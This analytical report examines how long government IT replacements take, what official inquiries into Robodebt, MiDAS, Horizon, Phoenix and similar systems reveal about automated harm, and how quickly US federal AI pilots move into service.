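The 11-year figure describes hard cases, however. GAO gave systems up to ten points for age, and in its final round added five points if the agency had no plan to modernise. This scoring over-represents systems that agencies were already neglecting, and ordinary ones probably get replaced sooner. The 11 years also run from the date GAO published its list, so they include any wait for a project to start. That is one reason the figure is so much longer than the 3.9 years that McKinsey found for the average public IT project.

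The same audit also includes a sample with the opposite bias, drawn from successful projects. Agencies gave GAO 94 examples of successful modernisations from 2014 to 2018, and the five that GAO described took between just under three years and a little over four. If a forecaster knows only that an agency ought to replace a critical old system, roughly a decade is a reasonable estimate. If the agency has a contract, a budget and a team, four years is a reasonable best case.

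### The 2025 list

In 2025 GAO repeated the exercise and picked 11 of 69 systems. Their median age was 41 years. GAO checked each plan for milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system.

| Agency | Age of system (years) | Modernisation plan | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 41 | Incomplete | 2031 |
| Commerce | 30 | Incomplete | No full date |
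| Defense | 60 | None | None |
| Energy | 25 | None | None |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Incomplete | No full date |
| Homeland Security | 30 | Complete | September 2026 |
| Interior | 23 | Complete | August 2027 |
| Transportation | 31 | Incomplete | 2030 |
| Treasury (first system) | 59 | Incomplete | No full date |
| Treasury (second system) | 51 | Incomplete | No full date |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | Complete | December 2028 |

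Only five of the 11 systems had a completion date for the full replacement. Agencies had already begun replacing seven of them without a complete plan, including the Defense system, which had no plan at all. Since 2016, GAO has asked the White House budget office to make agencies identify the systems they need to replace. The office had not done so by 2025, when GAO asked Congress to consider requiring plans by law. Congress had not passed such a requirement by February 2026.

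### Why replacement takes so long

Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT. About 80% of it goes to running and maintaining existing systems, leaving roughly $20 billion for everything new. The share was also about 80% in 2019. It covers modern systems as well as old ones, so it doesn't show how much agencies spend on old systems alone.

Replacing an old system is also often a poor bargain for the agency. The taxpayer system on the 2019 list cost the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about $16 million a year to run, including labour, and the agency estimated that replacing it would cost $1.6 billion, enough to run the old system for about a century. The Air Force, by contrast, expected to spend $12 million and save $34 million a year, and it finished its project. The IRS comparison leaves out the risk of a breakdown or security breach, and what the old software can't do, such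 as give staff a current view of a taxpayer's account. But those costs are uncertain and may fall on a later administration, while the $1.6 billion comes out of current budgets.

The IRS's schedule shows how easily such a project is set aside for other work, even without a technical failure. The agency aimed to replace its main file of individual taxpayers, which is almost certainly the same system, by 2030. It then suspended two projects essential to the replacement and moved their staff to higher priorities, which left it with no completion date. In April 2023, after receiving additional funding, it set a new target of fiscal year 2028.

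An agency has to pay for both the old and new systems until the replacement is finished. In GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), a podcast interview, Walsh warned against ending up with a new system and an old one that both need maintaining. Because of delays, the Department of Education kept one old student aid system longer than planned, which cost at least $26.5 million. Switching off the old system early to save that money is risky, as Canada found with its Phoenix payroll system.

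Running old and new systems side by side helps explain why savings arrive so late. Congress set up the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to lend agencies money for replacing old systems. By June 2025 it had put $1.03 billion into 68 projects, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Agencies expected to save $1.06 billion but had saved $13.5 million. Only two of the six completed projects that GAO could judge had met their savings targets or were on track to meet them. VA cut one project's expected savings from $210 million to $35 million because it was still paying for licences that its estimate had left out. Agencies had also cancelled seven projects, about 10%. This is double the share that Swedish agencies abandoned, and it could rise because most of the projects were still active.

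Budgets, staff and leaders also change during the work. The Office of Personnel Management told GAO in 2019 that its plan was incomplete because its leadership had changed and its funding was uncertain. The Department of Homeland Security has had worse disruption. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 27 of its large programmes, including ships and aircraft as well as IT, and eight of them lost at least a fifth of their staff in fiscal year 2025. The department dissolved its central oversight office in October 2025 and partly restored it in May 2026. It also went without regular appropriations for about four of the seven months from October 2025 to April 2026.

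The same audit shows how official figures can hide delay. Of 19 programmes with approved targets, 18 were meeting their latest ones, but 15 of the 19 had revised their targets since first setting them, and their combined costs had risen by 26%.

Some agencies don't know exactly what they have to replace. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had conflicting counts of its network devices. SSA OIG's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024), an audit by Ernst & Young for the Social Security Administration's inspector general, found that the agency lacked an adequate process for identifying and tracking its legacy systems.

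### Universal Credit

Britain's Universal Credit was harder than any of these projects because the government was replacing the benefits as well as the computer systems. It merged six working-age benefits, run by two departments and hundreds of local councils, into a single monthly payment. In 2011 the Department for Work and Pensions planned to finish by October 2017.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its first claims for Universal Credit in April 2013, in one part of north-west England. Government reviewers had already forced it to rethink the programme, and that September the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor, reported that the department had written off £34 million of new IT. For the next few years the department ran two versions, extending the first to simple claims while another team built an online service to replace it. In June 2018 the auditors reported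 that the department had spent £1.9 billion and expected to finish in March 2023. About a tenth of the expected claimants were on the new benefit. The auditors concluded that there was no practical alternative to continuing, because the department had already reorganised so much around the new system.

In 2020 ministers moved the date to September 2024. In November 2022 they postponed the transfer of people on an older sickness benefit until 2028, and in 2024 the government brought it forward, aiming to finish by early 2026. Even on that plan, the programme would end more than eight years late.

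In 2011, Universal Credit was expected to take about six more years to complete. The estimate was nearly five years in 2018 and more than five in late 2022. For a programme like this, years already spent are weak evidence that it will finish soon. Some of the delay was a political choice, since the 2022 postponement was a budget decision. A late system can still work well, and Universal Credit's online service handled nearly a million claims in the second half of March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy.

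### The furlough scheme

In 2020 the British government built a payment system in weeks. On 20 March it announced that it would pay most of the wages of employees whose work had stopped. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), opened the claims website on 20 April, and employers claimed for about a million workers on the first day. The scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs.

HMRC could move this fast partly because it had no old records to convert and no old system to keep running. Employers already reported each worker's pay to HMRC every payday, so it could check claims against data it held. Employers also made the claims and passed on the money, which spared HMRC from dealing with millions of individuals. The basic rule was simple, covering 80% of wages up to £2,500 a month. Ministers wanted speed and accepted losses that would have been hard to justify in a permanent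 benefit. HMRC's working assumption in 2020 was that 5% to 10% of the payments might be wrong or fraudulent. People whom the payroll data did not cover, such as some who had just changed jobs, could miss out.

The payroll reporting had taken years to introduce. HMRC brought it in from 2013, partly because Universal Credit needed up-to-date earnings data, so the month-long delivery depended on an earlier, slower project. An agency with clean data and a simple rule might add an AI service about as quickly, but that would be weak evidence of how fast it could replace the system that holds the data.

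### Whether AI shortens the work

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much AI tools speed up the replacement of government systems. Indirect evidence suggests faster coding alone would help only modestly. In *IT Project Failures, Causes and Cures*, Lauesen (2020) investigated five troubled Danish government projects much as aviation boards investigate crashes. Only one of the 37 root causes he found concerned programming, namely unexpected problems getting the new system to work with others. Most of the rest concerned analysis, purchasing, design, deployment and management. The sample is small and skewed toward projects that attracted national attention, and Lauesen notes that suppliers may have kept quiet about programming troubles. The count of causes also does not show how much time each one took.

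Still, faster coding and testing can save at most the time those steps take. If they took 30% of a ten-year replacement, doubling their speed would save a year and a half, and making them instant would save three years. Automated code conversion is not new. One of GAO's five successes was an Air Force supply system whose owners converted millions of lines of COBOL, a programming language from 1959, into the newer language Java. They credited automated tools for part of their success, but the project still took 34 months.

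AI might help more before the coding starts. The Office of Personnel Management delayed two milestones on a new financial system by a year, partly because too few of its staff understood the old one. A model that can read and explain old code would ease that shortage. Lower costs would also change which replacements are worth starting. If the IRS could replace its taxpayer file for $160 million instead of $1.6 billion, the price would equal ten years of running costs rather than a hundred.

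At the old rate of 6% a year, agencies would finish replacing about two of the seven remaining 2019 systems on GAO's list by February 2030, but their own plans imply at least four. If the old rate still held, the chance of four or more would be about 9%, so four completions would be moderate evidence that replacement had sped up. More money or firmer management could also be the reason for the speedup.

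## What official inquiries show about harm

Budget databases record what governments spent and when projects finished, but contain almost nothing about the people a system hurt. That evidence comes mostly from inquiries, courts and inspectors general, which can demand internal papers and question officials. Six cases have especially full records: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Michigan's unemployment-fraud system MiDAS, Britain's Post Office Horizon, Canada's Phoenix payroll system and the VA's new health record system. They are the closest precedents for an agency relying on software that gets people's cases wrong, though none involved a language model.

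### Three governments that wrongly demanded money

Australia's Department of Human Services piloted the scheme later called Robodebt in 2015 and launched it nationally in September 2016. The department compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported to it with those employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered, often the whole year. It then treated any resulting overpayment as a debt.

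Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's income over the year's 26 fortnights to check their benefit claims, although the law based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing, would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and reported that government lawyers had raised this problem in late 2014. The new system sent out 20,000 notices a week, whereas officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand.

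Nobody knows what share of the debts was wrong, because the government cancelled every debt based on averaging instead of recalculating each one. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimates that the department had raised debts against about 433,000 people. A class action brought those affected A$112 million in 2022, and a settlement approved in June 2026 provides another A$475 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for payment, almost 12 years after the scheme's launch. Ministers had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at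 A$2.4 billion.

Michigan's unemployment agency let software called MiDAS decide on its own whether a claimant had committed fraud. The system helped produce tens of thousands of fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. The state later reviewed 62,784 of them that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator.

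In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so the software was often right about the overpayment and wrong about the fraud. The difference between the 85% and 44% reversal rates may overstate the value of human checking, since the cases sent to investigators were probably not typical. Even so, a 44% reversal rate shows that human review does not make a finding reliable. The state agreed to refund $20.8 million, and according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), a court approved a further $20 million in January 2024.

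In the Dutch childcare allowance case, much of the harm came from the law. A parent who could not document part of a year's childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's allowance. The tax authority also stopped payments to entire groups of parents when it suspected some of them of fraud. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) dates the first internal warnings to August 2013. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose whom to investigate, and the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance ministry €2.75 million for violations that included using applicants' nationality in that model between 2016 and 2018. The parliamentary committee's remit excluded those risk profiles, so its report can't show how much of the harm came from the model rather than from officials and the law.

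Almost 70,000 parents applied for redress. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and awarded them an average of €40,418, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report on the scheme, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Those awards total about €1.8 billion. The government told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that it had budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, or about €258,000 per recognised victim. The rest of the budget covers further damages, debt relief, help for children and former partners, and administration.

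### From a cancelled benefits card to the Horizon convictions

In May 1996 Britain's Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters, the company that ran the post offices, jointly hired ICL Pathway to replace paper benefit books with a payment card and to computerise post office counters. ICL belonged to the Japanese company Fujitsu. The work fell far behind schedule, and the government abandoned the card in May 1999. The social security department and the Post Office wrote off about £700 million between them. Anyone reviewing the project in 2000 would have recorded its failure and its cost, but no harm to individuals.

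Post Office Counters kept the part of the system that handled branch accounts, which became Horizon, and began installing it nationwide in 1999. Faults in the software could make a branch appear short of money. Postmasters' contracts made them liable for many shortfalls, so the Post Office demanded that they pay, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not, and postmasters had little access to such evidence.

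The Independent dates the wrongful convictions from 1999 to 2015. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted and reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Nobody has established how often Horizon produced a false shortfall. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in the system could have caused the shortfalls and had done so many times. By June 2025 victims had received more than £1 billion, which is more than the 1999 write-off, not adjusted for inflation.

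A cost database would probably have missed all of this. The Oxford researchers leave out terminated projects, so the card would not appear, and the accounting system would look like a completed project in use. A forecaster who used cost as a proxy for harm would have seen the cancelled card as the disaster and Horizon as the part that the Post Office had saved.

### Phoenix and the veterans' health record

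Canada's federal government began paying staff through Phoenix in February 2016, and by April the system covered about 290,000 employees. Phoenix underpaid some people, overpaid others and paid some nothing. To stay within budget, its managers had dropped or postponed more than 100 planned functions, including some for handling back pay, and they had cancelled a pilot. The government had also cut most of the pay advisers who could have corrected mistakes by hand. Canada's auditor general sampled employees' pay for the 2016–17 fiscal year and found that 62% of those sampled had received at least one incorrect payment. The government later compensated many staff with extra leave or payments of up to C$2,500.

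VA began using its new health record at a medical centre in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020. If a doctor's order for a test or referral lacked a destination the software recognised, it went into an "unknown queue" that staff had not heard of. More than 11,000 orders had gone there by June 2021, and the patients did not necessarily get the care their doctors had requested. VA's clinical reviewers linked the queue to 149 cases of harm, two of them major. The department's inspector general published the findings in July 2022. Patients seeking compensation must bring ordinary claims because VA has no separate scheme for them.

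### How long authorities took to admit the harm

The table gives the detection lag for each case.

| Case | Harm began | Authority acknowledged it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | February 2016 | July 2016, senior officials | 5 months |
| VA health record | October 2020 | July 2022, inspector general | 21 months |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | December 2016, state's first review | 38 months |
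| Robodebt | September 2016 | November 2019, minister and Federal Court | 38 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | By August 2013 | November 2019, official advisory committee | 75 months |
| Horizon | Late 1999 | December 2019, High Court | About 240 months |

The median lag is 38 months, but the dates are debatable. The Dutch lag falls to four years if it is measured to the National Ombudsman's critical report of August 2017, which the government treated as an isolated case. In Michigan, the agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015, and FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes a critical audit the following April. But the scale of the error became official only with the first partial review, which found 93% of the findings wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A formal apology can take longer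 still. Australia's prime minister apologised for Robodebt in June 2020, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's banking regulator.

Phoenix's pay errors came to light quickly because employees could see them on their payslips and their employer had no reason to think they were lying. By July 2016 the government acknowledged problems for more than 80,000 employees. Postmasters and welfare claimants were in a much worse position because the authorities treated the computer's output as evidence against the people complaining about it. Robodebt recipients had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

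The authorities also had a financial reason not to look too closely. Repaid shortfalls went to the Post Office. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the budget. A second Dutch inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), criticised business cases that relied on money recovered from claimants and so encouraged officials to look for fraud where none existed.

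An early investigation can miss harm. By January 2017 newspapers were widely reporting false Robodebt demands, and Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme. Its April 2017 report concluded that the scheme raised accurate debts based on the available information. For the next two years, ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. In August 2018 external lawyers drafted an opinion that income averaging was unlawful, but the department that had requested the opinion never had it finalised. The government changed course only after two welfare recipients went to court.

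### Broken software and bad rules

Phoenix harmed people in Canada because it did not work as its designers intended, and more testing would have helped. Australia's Robodebt mostly worked as intended, but what its designers intended was unlawful. Testing can show whether software averages incomes correctly, but not whether averaging is legal. Lawyers identified this main fault before anyone had built the system.

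Victims are easier to find when a bad rule caused the harm. Australia could search its records for every debt based on income averaging and cancel them all. The Dutch had to examine parents' files one by one. Their quick first check missed about 14,740 people whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, roughly a third of the total.

A language model can fail as MiDAS did or as Phoenix did. If an agency instructs it to treat every unexplained gap in income as fraud, the agency will repeat MiDAS's error. Even with sound instructions, the model may misread a date in one claim, overlook an illness in another and give a different answer when the same claim is run again. Those errors resemble Phoenix's but are harder for the victim to notice, because an employee knows what their salary should be, while a claimant who receives a fluent refusal letter may not know that it misstates the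 evidence.

Errors that vary from case to case are also harder to detect through complaints. Thousands of Australians received the same kind of false demand in the same few weeks, so journalists saw a pattern. If a model makes a different mistake in each of a thousand letters, each complaint looks like an isolated error. Investigators may find no common cause, and an agency that wanted to compensate everyone would have to recheck every file.

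The agency can still measure the error rate by sampling. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong and reviewers check *n* decisions at random, the chance that they see at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of decisions are wrong, checking 50 gives a 39% chance of finding a mistake, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance. In an office that makes 100,000 decisions a year, that error rate would give 1,000 people a wrong decision, so 300 careful checks are little work by comparison. Michigan did not review its findings in large numbers until after it had stopped making them automatically. Sampling works only if reviewers go back to the original evidence, because a reviewer who reads only the model's summary will miss whatever it left out.

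The comparison favours language models in some ways. The Dutch committees blamed a rigid system that could not take account of individual circumstances. A model that reads a parent's explanation could in principle notice that a missing receipt is a mistake and not fraud. Human decisions are also far from perfect. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions they heard on appeal, although people are more likely to appeal decisions that are wrong.

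### Why six scandals do not give a rate

Inquiries provide a numerator without a denominator. They show that a handful of systems did serious harm, but a base rate also requires the number of comparable systems that did not. Inquiries are also expensive and politically difficult, so governments usually hold them only when many people have suffered and someone has already forced the issue into public view. The number of inquiries is roughly

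inquiries = systems in use × chance of serious harm × chance that serious harm leads to an inquiry

Suppose governments run 1,000 comparable systems and six lead to official inquiries. That would fit a 1% chance of serious harm per system if 60% of harmful systems led to an inquiry, and would fit a 20% chance equally well if only 3% did. The inquiries alone don't help a forecaster choose between 1% and 20%.

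For some scandals, the number of people in the programme is available, but dividing by it can give a misleading rate of harm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens put the number of Dutch households receiving childcare benefit at about 583,000. Dividing the number of recognised victims by that figure gives 7.5%, but the true share is lower because the victims accumulated over many years, during which far more than 583,000 households received the benefit.

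The closest attempt at a wider sample is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. It identifies 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The researchers found them by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and official documents, mostly during 2020. Of the 61 systems, 32 were in policing and law, 12 in welfare and benefits, and five in child protection.

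Public bodies cancelled systems after implementation in 31 of the 61 cases, after a pilot in nine and during development in three. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, many of them on facial recognition. Across all 61 cases, officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the decisions. Of the 31 cancellations after implementation, 17 involved critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge. This fits the six inquiries, in which outsiders did much to expose harm.

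The 61 cases do not give a failure rate. A cancellation can be a success, as when the German state of Baden-Württemberg dropped a predictive policing trial after commissioning an outside review of it. The list also leaves out harmful systems that nobody cancelled, and it depends on what experts remembered and journalists covered. More than half of the cases came from North America, which may reflect the searchers' contacts more than where systems fail. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to identify patterns with certainty without public registers of systems in use.

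The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the Australian government consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that departments publish their algorithms for experts to examine. A regulator that audited a random selection of systems, including those with no complaints, could estimate how often such systems cause harm. US agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, some of which still lack required safeguards, but these inventories only count systems and don't record who was harmed.

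### Harm from generative AI so far

The best-documented harms from generative AI in government in 2025 and 2026 involve false statements in official documents. In May 2025 a White House commission on children's health published a report that cited studies that did not exist. Some references contained traces of ChatGPT output, but the White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the report. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a review of Australia's system of welfare penalties. Deloitte had used a language model, and the review contained invented references and a made-up quotation from the court judgment that ended Robodebt.

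Other errors were closer to decisions that affect people. In 2025 a member of the US government's cost-cutting team used a language model to identify VA contracts to cancel. ProPublica found that the model had read only the beginning of each contract and had valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, when some were worth about $35,000. VA canceled some contracts on the list, but staff had also reviewed them, so it is unclear how many it would have kept without the model. Two US federal judges admitted in October 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained serious errors. The judges had withdrawn the orders months earlier.

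In Britain, West Midlands Police gave a safety panel an intelligence report that mentioned a football match that never took place. The panel barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a game in Birmingham in November 2025. The chief constable told members of parliament that the police had not used AI, then admitted in January 2026 that the false match had come from Microsoft's Copilot. The report had other faults, so the ban might have gone ahead without the false match.

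These cases came to light within about three months because the documents were public or had powerful opponents. Anyone can look up a citation, and a lawyer on the losing side has good reason to. But only one person outside the agency may ever read a wrong summary in a benefits file. In January 2026 the VA's inspector general warned that the department had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks to patients from the AI chat tools its clinicians were using. The public count of cases would look the same whether harm of that kind was common or rare.

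The six older cases give a rough idea of how incomplete today's count may be. A system that began harming people in January 2025 has been running for 23 months, and only two of the six detection lags in the table are shorter than that. Only Phoenix's lag is shorter than the 11 months since January 2026. If harmful systems started at an even rate over 2025 and 2026 and had the same spread of lags, authorities would have acknowledged about 15% of them by December 2026, and the true total would be about seven times the known one.

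The factor of seven is very uncertain. Small problems that an agency fixes in a week never lead to inquiries, so the six lags are probably longer than those for harm in general. But the table also leaves out scandals that nobody has uncovered yet, which include the longest lags. If adoption has grown so fast that most harmful systems started recently, an even smaller share of them would have come to light.

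The lack of any reported harm on the scale of Robodebt is so far weak evidence of safety. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that some agency's use of generative AI is already causing such a harm, and thinks that one would have a 15% chance of having come to light by now. Hearing of none should lower the estimate only from 50% to about 46%. A system launched at the start of 2025 will reach the median lag of 38 months in March 2028, and an absence of scandals by then would be much stronger evidence of safety.

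## What government records show about AI in use

Official inquiries cannot provide a rate of harm because nobody knows how many similar systems caused no harm. The nearest thing to a full list of government AI uses is the inventory that US federal agencies must publish each year. It covers thousands of projects at every stage from planning to retirement, so it might also provide a base rate for how often government AI projects enter service.

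### What the inventory counts

A 2020 executive order and a later law, the Advancing American AI Act, require the inventory, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the rules. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies assign each use case a stage. In pre-deployment, the agency is still building or buying the system. A pilot is a limited trial, and a deployed system has been authorised or is being used for the agency's work. An agency that drops a use case must list it as retired for one more year.

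The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not report their AI use, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. Since 2025, agencies have also reported 20 common uses of commercial software, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, on a separate form, where one tick can cover an agency's whole staff. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 of the 45 agencies that filled in the form named Microsoft Copilot, but the form does not cover how each agency uses or oversees it. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025 (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*), but a rollout of that size may appear on the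 form as a single tick.

The entries in the main list also differ enormously in size. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages as use cases, sometimes more than once. VA lists individual models of ultrasound machine separately. OMB doesn't ask agencies how many people use a tool, how many claims it handles or whether anyone's job has changed, so a program that two analysts open once a month counts the same as one that reads every claim. In 2024, agencies had to state whether their riskier systems could act without direct human involvement, the closest the inventory came to measuring integration, but OMB dropped the question in 2025.

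The number of AI projects an agency lists can grow much faster than the number it uses. VA's list grew by 60% between 2024 and 2025, but its active uses rose only from 130 to 138, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). Most of the other entries were projects that VA had not yet deployed or had just retired.

### How fast the count has grown

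GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that AI use cases at the 11 agencies it examined rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, went from 32 use cases to 282 and accounted for nearly half of the increase. These counts are good evidence that agencies started many generative AI projects in 2024, but weak evidence of how much work agencies did with them.

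The government-wide list of AI uses had 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Some news reports put the growth in the last year at 105% and others at about 70%, because OMB published two totals for 2024. In mid-January 2025, *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025) reported more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. After late submissions, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses at 41 agencies as of 23 January. The 105% figure in GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) compares the final 2025 list with an early 2024 count of 1,757. Growth from the fuller 2024 list was 69%.

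GovExec counted 56 agencies that submitted reports in 2025, but the main list contains entries from only 41. The larger number probably includes agencies that sent only the form for commercial software or a notice that they did not use AI.

Even the 69% increase overstates how much more AI agencies were using. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from reporting research projects for the first time, not from a major change in use. Without NASA, the growth was 51%. The Department of Energy went from 79 entries to 340, and if that rise also came from reporting changes, growth excluding both agencies was about 40%. Moving commercial tools to their own form probably lowered the count. The fivefold rise since 2023 is even less reliable, because 15 of the 20 inventories GAO reviewed that year had missing or inaccurate information.

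Five agencies (Health and Human Services, NASA, VA, Energy and Justice) reported just over half of all cases in 2025. Brookings calculated that large agencies reported an average of 211 cases, midsize agencies 48 and small agencies five. A forecast for the federal government based on these totals would therefore mostly reflect a few very large agencies.

### How many pilots entered service

Nearly 60% of the 2025 cases with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier, according to Brookings. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's file, counts 1,479 cases in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. Another 338 entries have no standard stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 cases as deployed or piloted, which matches the tally only if all 338 are treated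 as active. Without them, the total is 1,480.

A snapshot like this can't show whether the unfinished projects are moving toward use or stuck. That requires following the same projects from year to year, which the public files make hard. The 2024 file has no project identifiers. In 2025, 704 entries had none, and OMB's rules let agencies delete the identifier column before publishing. Das and colleagues therefore matched entries with identical or nearly identical titles, used software to suggest pairs among the rest based on titles, descriptions and offices, and reviewed the most likely pairs by hand. Names can change as a project advances. For example, "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" in 2024 became "Taxpayer 90" in 2025.

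They linked 1,332 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 to an entry in 2025. The table shows the 2025 status of the linked projects that agencies had not deployed in 2024.

| Stage in 2024 | Linked projects | Deployed by 2025 | Retired by 2025 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 171 | 51 (30%) | 29 (17%) | 91 (53%) |
| Pre-deployment | 543 | 75 (14%) | 128 (24%) | 340 (63%) |

Agencies thus put about 30% of their pilots into service within roughly a year. Of the 91 pilots that they neither deployed nor retired, 62 were still pilots. If the same yearly rates continued, the share of pilots that eventually entered service would be

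deployed / (deployed + retired) = 51 / (51 + 29) ≈ 64%

and agencies would have deployed or dropped half of the pilots after about 13 months. Projects at an earlier stage did much worse. Agencies were 1.7 times as likely to retire them within the year as to deploy them, although some of the survivors had moved on to a pilot.

This is the closest available figure to a base rate for government AI, but it has several weaknesses. About 38% of the 2024 entries have no match. If pilots went unmatched at the same rate as other entries, there were about 274 pilots in 2024, and roughly 103 of them can't be traced. The deployment rate would be 19% if agencies deployed none of those 103, and 56% if they deployed all of them. Neither extreme is likely, since some untraced projects ended and others went into service under a new name. A deployment rate of 20% to 40% seems reasonable.

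The categories also changed between the two years. For 2024, Das and colleagues treat a stage called "implementation and assessment" as the pilot stage, but it may have included systems that agencies were already rolling out. That would make the 30% too high as a rate for small trials. The figure also covers a single year, in which a new administration cut staff and pressed agencies to adopt AI faster.

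A bigger limitation is that OMB counts a system as deployed once an agency has authorised it for use, even if few people use it. The 30% therefore measures organisational adoption, and the rate of integration must be lower. By comparison, agencies finished replacing about 6% of the remaining systems on GAO's 2019 list of critical legacy systems each year, a fifth of the rate at which agencies put AI pilots into service. A forecaster should expect a federal agency to add an AI tool much faster than it can replace the system underneath it.

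Agencies also abandon AI projects at a much higher rate than conventional ones. In a single year they retired 22% of the linked projects that were not yet in service, while Swedish agencies abandoned about 5% of their IT projects without any result over more than a decade. But stopping an AI trial can cost very little, and Brookings notes that a pilot may be obsolete before it reaches full scale because models improve so quickly. A high retirement rate may mean that agencies are experimenting cheaply, whereas a cancelled payroll system is almost always a loss.

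### What other countries record

Britain's National Audit Office surveyed public bodies in autumn 2023 instead of relying on the uses they chose to list. Of the 87 bodies that replied, 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses, and 70% were piloting or planning it. Because the survey included bodies without AI, it can measure the share that have adopted it, which a list of use cases cannot. But it predates most of the growth in the American list and does not follow individual projects.

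Most governments record less than the United States does. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that governments increasingly require others to be transparent about AI but seldom disclose their own use of it. Canada published a first version of a federal register in 2025 and plans to replace it by the end of 2026. Das and colleagues expect that entries in the new version will not be linked to those in the old one, as happened in the United States, unless they carry permanent identifiers. With those identifiers, Canada could become a better source for base rates than the United States within a few years.

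### Contractors and spending

According to Brookings, contractors had a part in 72% of the deployed cases for which agencies explained how they had developed the system. Among projects not yet in service, contractors and in-house teams were roughly even. Brookings suggests that agencies may be building more of their newer projects themselves, or that they may be able to build a prototype but need a supplier to run it for thousands of users. The data from Das and colleagues slightly favour the first explanation, since the share of linked projects with some in-house work rose from 60% to 77% between 2024 and 2025, but OMB reworded the options in between.

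If agencies do need suppliers to get beyond a prototype, the slow purchasing that delays other government IT will delay AI as well. *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* (Collins, 2026) lists the main obstacles from an April 2026 GAO study of how agencies buy AI. Officials lacked access to data scientists and other experts who could judge bids and test how well suppliers' systems performed, and they had trouble understanding what AI would cost. Some agencies bought AI for a need they had defined, while others adopted products that suppliers had proposed. Some rented AI as a continuing service, for which cost ratios are hard to calculate.

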